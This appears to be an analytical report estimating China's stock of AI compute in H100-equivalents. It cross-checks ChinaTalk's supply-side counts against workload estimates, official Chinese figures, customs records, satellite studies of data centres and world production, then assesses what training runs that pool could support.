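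Rounding too early also causes errors, so the ledger should keep every digit until the final sum. The November total of 6 million, for example, comes from dividing 1.2 million by "roughly a fifth". A share of 22% would give 5.5 million, and a share of 18% would give 6.7 million.

The November figure also casts doubt on the April ranges. Subtracting the roughly 1.5 million H100e that China probably added at home during 2026 leaves about 3.3 million inside the country at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's April ranges for the three domestic parts total at most 3.0 million. Either the stock grew much faster in 2026 than the separate estimates suggest, or the April ranges were too narrow.

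## Checking the total by other routes

The totals so far all start from chips that companies sold, smuggled, made or rented out. Many of these totals use the same evidence, so they could agree because of a shared mistake. Analysts can check them by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do, using the Chinese government's own figures, following chips through customs, looking for data centres in satellite images, or subtracting every chip with a known owner from world production.

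### Counting the work

A day after publishing its supply-side count of about 2.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk ran a second article in which another writer, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China's AI services need. He also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare notes until they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it might be on the right track.

| Step in the demand-side estimate | H100e |
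|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference at an average moment | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference, if 55% are busy at any time | 431,000 |
| Add a pool of 128,000 chips for training | 558,000 |
| All chips, if 20% of the whole fleet is in use | 2.8 million |

The inference figure is a sum of guesses about different services. Business use of AI models through APIs needs about 50,000 H100e, the largest category, though ChinaTalk considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 plausible. Recommendation systems need 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses need 45,000, the number Corvino trusts least. The 300 million people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question need 1,000.

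For training, ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million hours on H800 chips that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, and raised that by half because it suspects Chinese labs of under-reporting. It then added up the runs it expects from five large labs, ten medium-sized ones, several state and military-linked groups and some specialised developers. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times the adjusted V3 figure. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so China would need 128,000 H100e.

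The last step allows for the same idle time twice. ChinaTalk divides 558,000 chips by 20%, which it defines as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But about half of the 558,000 are idle on average, because the inference figure already includes 194,000 idle chips and the training pool is unused for eight months of the year.

The number to divide is the number of chips that are busy on average. Spread over all 8,760 hours of the year, 298 million H100e-hours is the work of about 34,000 chips running nonstop, so the calculation becomes:

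(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

ChinaTalk's range for fleet use, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 2.7 million down to 900,000. Fleet use would have to be just under 10% to match the earlier total of 2.8 million.

Most of the double counting would disappear if the 20% was meant as the share of chips in service, with the rest in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. But four fifths of China's chips would then have been out of service while Chinese companies were paying smugglers for more. That is hard to believe, especially for rented chips, which make up over a third of the supply-side total, because a company has little reason to rent a chip and leave it idle. There is some evidence of waste inside China, though it would take a great deal of it to reach 2.8 million. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,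 a government research institute, reports that the load on AI computing centres varies widely, especially at those built by local governments.

Official token data raise a different doubt. ChinaTalk assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour when it estimated the chips needed to serve OpenAI's business customers. According to the Fujian provincial government (2026), officials put China's token use at 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026. At ChinaTalk's rate, 100 trillion a day would take 5.2 million H100e running around the clock, more than any estimate of China's total compute at the time. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, reports about 21,100 trillion tokens for all of 2025, which would take 3 million H100e running all year.

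ChinaTalk's rate must be far too low for this traffic. To handle 100 trillion tokens a day with 237,000 H100e, each would have to process about 18 million an hour, 22 times ChinaTalk's rate. That may be achievable, since services usually count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and reading takes much less compute. At ChinaTalk's own rate, its 50,000 H100e for business use would process only about 1 trillion tokens a day. ChinaTalk seems to have greatly underestimated both the number of tokens and the speed of the chips. The first error makes its estimate of the chips needed too low and the second makes it too high, and it isn't clear which is larger.

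The demand-side estimate is useful mainly as a lower bound. On ChinaTalk's workload figures, China would need at least about 560,000 H100e, but the match with the supply-side count at 2.8 million is not evidence that the count is right.

### The official Chinese figure

China's industry ministry regularly reports the country's "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute. At a press conference on 21 January 2026, Vice Minister Zhang Yunming put it at 1,590 exaflops (1.59 million petaflops) for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, or about 800,000 if they are 8-bit.

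The figures are 16-bit. The National Data Administration, the agency that oversees China's data policy, labels the figure "FP16" in its annual report on digital development, which Xinhua summarised in June 2026. Zhang used the same label for the March 2026 figure at a press conference in April.

| Date | AI compute, exaflops | Number format | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 32-bit | Not comparable |
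| March 2025 | 748 | Probably 16-bit | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | Probably 16-bit | 800,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 16-bit | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Probably 16-bit | 2.2 million |

The first row comes from an older system. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives China's total computing power at the end of 2024 as 280 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, and the Fujian provincial government (2025) reports that 90 of those were for AI. The government's 2025 target of 300 exaflops was also in 32-bit, as Hanso notes in *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Three months later, according to the Digital China Summit (2025), a government-backed technology conference, AI compute alone was 748 exaflops. Chip deliveries could not plausibly explain that increase. AI chips are many times faster in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic,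 so the ministry almost certainly changed the format. Comparing the first row with the fourth would therefore make it look as if China's AI compute had grown nearly eighteenfold in a year.

The official figure describes computing capacity in China, so the right comparison is with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside the country, which leaves out rented chips. The official figure is about 12% lower. It is unclear whether it includes smuggled chips. A data-centre owner has no legal reason to hide them from the ministry, but may worry about American sanctions on its suppliers. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count would be about 1.36 million, and the official figure would be 18% higher, perhaps partly because it includes older or weaker hardware that ChinaTalk leaves out.

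The official figures also grew by roughly the right amount. They rose by about 850,000 H100e between March and December 2025, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that China added about 1 million in the whole year. The timing is odd, though, because nearly all of the official increase came in the second half. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for June, only 40 more than in March. Nvidia sold China about 400,000 H20s that spring, which alone would add about 60 exaflops. The ministry may record chips only when data centres switch them on, or it may have added a batch of existing centres to its survey later in the year.

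Official figures for 2026 point to a much smaller stock of compute inside China than ChinaTalk's November estimate, which implies about 4.8 million H100e. According to the Digital China Summit (2026), the ministry reported 2,185 exaflops on 20 July. If growth continued at its first-half pace, that figure would reach about 2.7 million H100e by mid-November. Even if the ministry missed every smuggled chip, adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 and another 400,000 H100e for 2026 would bring the total to only about 3.8 million.

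The official number should be treated with caution. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that on 30 December 2025 the head of the National Data Administration said its national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops and schedule work on 96,000. The monitored capacity is at most 54% of the total announced three weeks later, so the rest must come from surveys or company reports. The ministry's figures may also not be fully independent of those from market-research firms. According to Gu, IDC and Inspur had estimated 725 exaflops for 2024, close to the ministry's first figure on the new basis. But their 2025 forecast of 1,037 exaflops and IDC's later figure of about 1,370 are both below the ministry's, so the ministry was not simply copying IDC by then.

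### Following chips through customs

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a database that combines customs records with estimates of each country's chip production. It finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The database assigns chips to countries by location, so a server in Johor counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance uses it.

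The compute implied by a 10% share depends on the date, because the world total is growing fast. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so 10% would be 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, it reached about 32 million by mid-2026, and 10% would be 3.2 million. The 2 million figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for the end of 2025, but 3.2 million is well above the official Chinese figure for June, which would be about 7% of 32 million.

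Transit countries are the main difficulty. A server may go from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, and adding up every country's imports would count it twice. Analysts usually correct for this by subtracting each country's re-exports from its imports, but that works only if the transit country records the re-exports. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's export records would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, even though China recorded them as imports.

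At the ratio of dollars to compute in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion corresponds to about 180,000 H100e. That would be a large correction to an estimate of smuggling through Malaysia, but it is less than 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Chinese import records are probably the better guide, because the smuggler's legal risk is mostly outside China. Neither country's records will help if the paperwork mislabels the servers.

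Customs categories are also much broader than AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a separate trade database, uses the international code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023, and Nvidia's compute revenue in the following fiscal year was about a third of that. To count AI chips from such records, an analyst has to judge which shipments contain them and what they cost.

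### The Horinger data centre

Huawei has been building a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia since October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 the site held about 81,000 H100e and its computing equipment drew 170 megawatts.

The estimate starts with satellite images, in which Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units. It works out how much heat they can remove and infers the electrical power from that. It judges whether a building is running from clues such as coloured streaks left in the images by moving fan blades, water vapour over the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, enough for the buildings now in use.

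Because power does not identify the chips, Epoch AI infers them from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimates about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The same 170 megawatts could run about 124,000 H100s at SemiAnalysis's figure of 1,370 watts per chip. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were occupied, the site would hold about 107,000 H100e.

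The date matters as much as the method:

| Date | Estimated H100e at Horinger |
|---|---|
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |

Most of ChinaTalk's count is dated to the end of 2025, when Horinger held only about 1% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates was inside China. Dividing the August figure by that total would overstate the site's share more than fourfold.

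A site like this is good evidence that Huawei has installed many chips and is adding more, but it doesn't show how many there are in the country. The National Data Administration's report, cited by Xinhua, counts 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips at the end of 2025. At the minimum size, those clusters would hold 420,000 chips, less than a tenth of the roughly 4.8 million in ChinaTalk's domestic count. The rest would have to be in clusters larger or smaller than 10,000 chips, or in storage.

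Satellite searches miss small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and missed the four smaller ones. Even worldwide, the large sites that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only about 15% of all AI compute. An equally complete inventory of Chinese sites would cover about 270,000 of 1.8 million H100e. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

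### What world production leaves over

Smuggled chips have to come from somewhere, so world production sets a limit on how many there can be. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from Epoch AI's data and subtracts the compute whose owner is known:

| Step | Million |
|---|---|
| World production | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Everyone else, known and unknown | 3.36 |

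The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e. According to the paper, much of the 3.36 million belongs to smaller companies that further work could identify, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. The paper treats that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The 1.12 million for China covers only legally bought and Huawei chips, so any smuggled ones should be in the 3.36 million. The smuggling estimates from ChinaTalk (452,000) and Epoch AI (660,000) both fit easily within that figure. The top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, would fit only if the paper overestimates how many of the other owners could be identified.

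ChinaTalk's November estimate fits less well. It implies that about 3.3 million H100e were in China at the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips bought legally and those made by Chinese companies leaves about 1.9 million that must have been smuggled, or nearly 60% of the whole remainder. Every other country's universities, governments and small cloud companies would have to share the other 1.4 million with any small operators that rent chips to Chinese firms. That is possible, but it gives reason to doubt the November total.

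This limit is not very firm, because the residual is a small difference between large numbers. A 5% error in the estimate of world production would move it by a million, and Epoch AI's counts of individual Nvidia chip generations have differed from the company's own figures by more than that.

### Which checks are independent

| Check | What it covers | H100e | What it shares with the supply-side count |
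|---|---|---|---|
| Workloads, corrected | All compute, including rented | 1.4 million (0.9–2.7 million) | Little, but it depends on a guess about idle chips |
| Official figure | Inside China, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | Possibly some market-research data |
| Customs | Inside China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | World sales, and probably estimates of Chinese production |
| Horinger | One site, August 2026 | 81,000 | Estimates of Huawei's sales |
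| World production | Limit on chips with no known owner | About 1 million | Nearly everything |

The production residual is the least independent check. Epoch AI builds its ownership data on its estimates of chip sales, and ChinaTalk relies on many of the same estimates. If Epoch AI's H20 price is wrong, the error appears on both sides of the comparison. The residual still helps rule out very high smuggling estimates, because those would require more chips than manufacturers seem to have made.

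Customs records provide an independent check on imported chips but not on the rest. If Chinese factories made about 900,000 of the 2 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, about 1.1 million were imported. ChinaTalk's figures for legal and smuggled chips add up to 912,000, and replacing its smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median raises the sum to 1.12 million. This comparison is the best outside support for the smuggling estimates, although rounding the share to 10% could cause an error of 100,000 H100e either way.

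The official figure is the closest to an independent measurement, since it seems to be based on data centres rather than sales. Together with the customs data, it makes a stock of 1.6 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 fairly credible. Neither source includes computing power rented abroad. The workload estimate does, but its range is too wide to confirm or rule out the 1.03 million H100e of rented chips in ChinaTalk's April total.

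## What the pool could train today

The size of China's chip stock limits how large a model it could train. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time gives that limit. For 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, the result is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

DeepSeek's figures support the 35%. The company reported that training its V3 model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a third of its 16-bit peak.

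The table applies the same calculation to ChinaTalk's April totals. It compares the results with the compute used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, usually estimated at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Grok 4 figure is the largest widely cited estimate for any model.

| Chips used for 90 days | H100e | FLOP | Runs the size of GPT-4 | Runs the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
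| Whole pool | 2.8 million | 7.6 × 10^27 | 360 | 15 |
| A tenth of the pool | 280,000 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 36 | 1.5 |
| Everything inside China | 1.8 million | 4.9 × 10^27 | 230 | 10 |
| A tenth of that | 180,000 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 23 | 1 |

ChinaTalk's November total of about 6 million H100e would roughly double the first two rows.

### How much compute known models took

The next table shows how many chips it would take to train each of several known models in 90 days. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) collects most of these figures. Those for LongCat 2.0 and Kimi K3 come from Tech Buzz China.

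| Model | Developer | Training compute, FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (disclosed) | 1,200 |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | 1.0 × 10^25 (estimated) | 3,700 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimated) | 7,700 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.4 × 10^25 (estimated) | 8,800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (disclosed) | 14,000 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 (estimated) | 24,000 |
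| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 (estimated) | 184,000 |

There seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed models that American companies released in 2026, so nobody outside those companies knows how large a training run China would need to match them.

A bigger run doesn't always produce a better model either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic:

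training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, so Tech Buzz China assumed 35 trillion tokens, the amount Meituan disclosed for LongCat. At that amount, K3's final run would have needed about 0.3% of ChinaTalk's April pool. If Moonshot used twice as much text, K3 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still small for a model that Western commentators have described as frontier-class.

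### American fleets

Training figures aren't available for the newest American models, so the next best comparison is how many chips their developers have. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly twice ChinaTalk's April total for all of China. Google rents out some of that compute, including to Anthropic, which was using about 1.2 million H100e at the time by ChinaTalk's estimate. The two companies' totals therefore overlap. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

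The difference is clearer at single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 H100e, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2, two thirds of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China at the end of 2025. In 90 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for training Grok 4.

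### What one company could put behind a run

No Chinese company can use the whole pool. The table below estimates how much of it a single large company could put into one training run. The shares in the first and third steps are assumptions, and the other two are rough estimates.

| Step | Share kept | H100e left | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | | 2,800,000 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| Chips one large company controls | 20% | 560,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
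| Chips it can spare from serving users | 23% | 129,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Chips of a single type | 50% | 64,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Allowance for Huawei's software | 60% | 39,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The result is about 1.6 times the estimate for GPT-5 and a fifth of the one for Grok 4.

A fifth of the pool is a generous estimate of one company's share. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. That is about 10,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the pool, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete with each other.

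**Users.** The 23% comes from ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate that China needs at least 558,000 H100e, of which training takes 128,000. Companies can move compute from serving users to training, but customers notice the reduced service. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving compute to training, Hindustan Times reports. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting usage again.

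**Chip types.** Chips from different designers use different software, connections and number formats. Tech Buzz China found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Some Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chips, so a company could run experiments and serve users on small batches of assorted chips and save its largest uniform cluster for the main training run. Rahman is more optimistic about mixing hardware within one run and cites recent experiments, but none of the large Chinese models in the table is known to have been trained this way.

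Slower chips also make training harder because a run needs more of them. ChinaTalk illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each, one in about 1.55 million chips and the other in about 7 million. In the second country, chips have to exchange data more often over links that are much slower than their own memory. Model updates can then arrive late or out of step, and in extreme cases training fails.

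**Software.** The 60% applies to Huawei's chips and comes from a reconstruction of the LongCat run by Tech Buzz China, which estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days on chips like the Ascend 910B, with each chip delivering about 6.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. An H100 at 35% utilisation delivers 3.5 × 10^14, so a 910B in this run equalled about 0.19 of an H100, compared with 0.34 in ChinaTalk's count.

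That ratio depends on Huawei's report that it reached 30% utilisation in an earlier training run on about 6,000 Ascends. For newer chips, the same analysis estimates that a GB300, worth about 2.5 H100e, trains eight to ten times as fast as an Ascend 910C. That would make a 910C worth 0.25 to 0.31 of an H100, about a third of its rated 0.77. At that value, the last row of the table falls to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below GPT-5.

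Huawei presumably services its own chips, so the lack of vendor service affects only smuggled ones. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how easily engineers from outside Nvidia could keep a large cluster of smuggled chips running, but Chinese buyers seem to think it can be done. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China. Few companies would pay that for equipment they expected to break down. Hindustan Times also reports that China has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, though people in the industry say these are far from enough to meet the demand for training.

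**Cluster size.** The company would need the table's 64,000 H100e, or about 84,000 Ascend 910Cs, at one site. China has at least one site that is large enough. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100e of 910Cs, possibly used by ByteDance. VNET, which runs it, says it handles training-related work. After the software discount, 90 days there would give 1.2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Most companies have far less. Chips spread over many small sites train a model less efficiently than the same chips in one building, and Rahman finds that the loss tends to grow with the number of sites.

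Rented chips avoid most of these discounts. Three sites in Johor hold most of the 700,000 H100e that Chinese tenants are thought to have gained in Southeast Asia between January and October 2026. If each has about 220,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, a tenant using one whole site for 90 days could perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for training Grok 4. Alibaba and ByteDance already do part of their large-scale training in the region, as Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The new American rule could end that training.

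### Large models on Chinese chips

The table assumes that a Chinese company can complete a large training run on Huawei chips. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them and couldn't, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that the pool could train a large model today. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and leaves the older 910B or something similar. Tech Buzz China calculated that the run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 such chips.

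Meituan reports that the run finished without engineers having to return to an earlier saved version of the model. The company grouped the chips into blocks of up to 48 machines with fast connections inside each block, which it says made training about 30% faster. Outsiders can't verify any of this, and Meituan has not published how long the run took or how often chips failed. But the account is technically plausible, and it weakens ChinaTalk's argument about slow chips, because Meituan apparently made 50,000 910Bs, which are weak chips, work together.

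LongCat is still a modest test of what the pool could train. It was trained with 10^25 FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4, and it scores near models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on independent benchmarks, well below the best. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the run would have taken about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. No Chinese company has claimed a run of that size on Chinese chips.

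The next test may be DeepSeek's V5. People familiar with the project told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek has been training the model on Ascends, and that success would show Chinese chips could handle large-scale frontier training. But TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs (about 81,000 H100e) in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and had no plans to train on those chips.

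Claims about training on Ascends can also be vague about which stage they cover. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends in some of the training for its previous model, V4, but did not establish which stage. Pre-training, when a model first learns from trillions of tokens, is the hardest stage for Huawei's chips. In much of the later work, the model writes answers and those answers are scored, which is closer to serving users. Tech Buzz China thinks 16,000 Ascends could do much of DeepSeek's later-stage training as well as answer its users' requests.

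Other evidence suggests that large runs on Chinese chips are rare. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but seldom to pre-train large ones. In one posting it quotes, Zhipu, a Beijing developer, says it trained an image-generation model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face's audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, found that Zhipu was also the only notable laboratory to disclose using Ascends. Many developers don't disclose their hardware, though a company using Chinese chips has less reason to hide them than one using banned American chips.

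### Traces of Blackwell chips

Will DePue's research group, UnemploymentLabs, found signs of Blackwell chips in leading Chinese models. The signs come from the random numbers that software fills a model with when training begins. The software divides this job among the chip's processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores the chip has, and traces of the pattern survive in the finished model. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores, while the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148 and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

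The group compared these patterns with models that anyone can download. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The group tested its method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

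There is strong evidence of which chip created a model's starting numbers, but weaker evidence of which chip trained it, since a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the group as saying that the match "supports, without proving" that Blackwells also did the training. Developers have little obvious reason to switch, so they probably used Blackwells for at least part of the run. The method can't test closed models, including many of the most advanced American ones.

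UnemploymentLabs also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. It priced some of these clusters at $200 million to $300 million, which would buy 2,900 to 4,300 chips at about $70,000 each. Tech Buzz China's figures are consistent with this. It calculated that 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish a K3-sized run in about five days, so 2,900 to 4,300 of them would take 58 to 86 days. Both estimates depend on guesses about how much text Moonshot used, and UnemploymentLabs says it is not confident in its chip counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

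The patterns don't show where the chips were. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells believed to be in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. If DeepSeek did try to remove them, these patterns remained. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that the US government also says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

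### The share usable for frontier work

In ChinaTalk's November model, 3.6 million H100e, roughly 60% of China's compute, are usable for frontier training. This figure includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Nearly all of the rented chips are in clusters that large, but only about half of those inside China are.

The cut-off of 2,000 chips is low. In 90 days, 2,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 took but only a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. Even 2,000 B200s would reach two thirds of the GPT-4 estimate. Many of the clusters in the 3.6 million may therefore be too small to train a frontier model on their own, though they would be useful for experiments and for serving users.

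The pool's total compute is therefore a misleading guide to how many large training runs it could support. At 35% utilisation, 3.6 million H100e could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, enough for about twenty runs the size of Grok 4. But each run would need a site with about 184,000 H100e, more than any known site inside China has. ChinaTalk describes its own figures as "illustrative, not gospel".

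### The final run and the work around it

Developing a new model takes much more compute than its final training run. The developer also tests designs and data on smaller models, repeats failed runs, and continues training after the main run. Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. On that estimate, Kimi K3 would have taken at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, and a model the size of Grok 4 would take at least 2.5 × 10^27.

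| Target | Final run, FLOP | Whole programme, FLOP | H100e needed for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 11,000 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 30,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 227,000 |

The last column assumes that chips run at 35% of peak all year. Its figures would be much higher for Ascends. Tech Buzz China estimates that a mostly domestic programme on the scale of K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. At their rated performance, those chips equal 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, at least twice the figure in the table.

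These totals suggest that ChinaTalk's estimate of 298 million H100e-hours of training a year for the whole country is probably too low. At 35% utilisation, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than was used to train Grok 4 alone. K3's final run would have taken about 19 million of those hours and the whole K3 programme about 95 million, so a mid-sized company would have used a third of all Chinese training compute on one model. The 23% training share in the earlier table may also be too low for companies whose main business is building models.

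Some experiments don't need a large cluster, so smaller groups of chips are more useful for the programme as a whole than for the final run. But a shortage of compute for experiments slows development. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

### If Beijing requisitioned the chips

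Requisition would remove the limits that come from ownership and commercial demand, but it would not improve Huawei's software or make smuggled chips easier to repair.

The quickest option would be to take over large sites that already exist. Horinger and Ulanqab together hold about 204,000 H100e, mostly in Ascend 910Cs. If both sites trained one model for 90 days, they would deliver between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after the software discounts, ignoring losses from the distance between them. Matching the compute estimated for Grok 4 would take about four and a half to eight months. If the experiments had to run on the same chips, the programme would take roughly two to three years.

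Beijing could also gather smuggled Nvidia chips in one place. Half of the 452,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would provide about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Officials would first have to find the chips, whose owners have good reasons to keep quiet. Engineers would then have to move them, build a new network around them, and keep the cluster running without Nvidia's help. This could take many months, and some chips might break during the move.

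The direct cost would be small for a state. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion to build and Ulanqab $8.4 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, using both sites for 90 days would cost about $0.9 billion in depreciation.

The harm to Chinese companies would be much larger. Demand for AI chips in China in 2026 far exceeds 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with a domestic supply of at most 3.5 million. The two sites hold roughly 270,000 chips, so taking them would widen a shortage of at least 1.5 million by up to 18%. Huawei and possibly ByteDance would have to move or cut back the services that run there. Taking chips from DeepSeek or Moonshot would also slow the researchers whose help the government would need most.

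Beijing would also have to choose who trains the model. Most leading Chinese laboratories have built their training software around Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's experience with R2 shows that switching to other chips can go badly. Meituan and Zhipu have reportedly trained models on Chinese chips, but neither has trained one nearly as large as Grok 4. A requisition would therefore work better if Beijing started a year or more before it needed the model than if it were responding to a crisis.

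## Whether the pool keeps pace with frontier training

A pool that could train several models the size of Grok 4 in 2026 might be too small to match the leading models of 2028, because American companies keep adding chips too. The size of the pool follows a simple rule:

next year's pool = chips inside China × (1 − yearly loss) + legal purchases + smuggled chips + Chinese-made chips + chips rented at the end of the year

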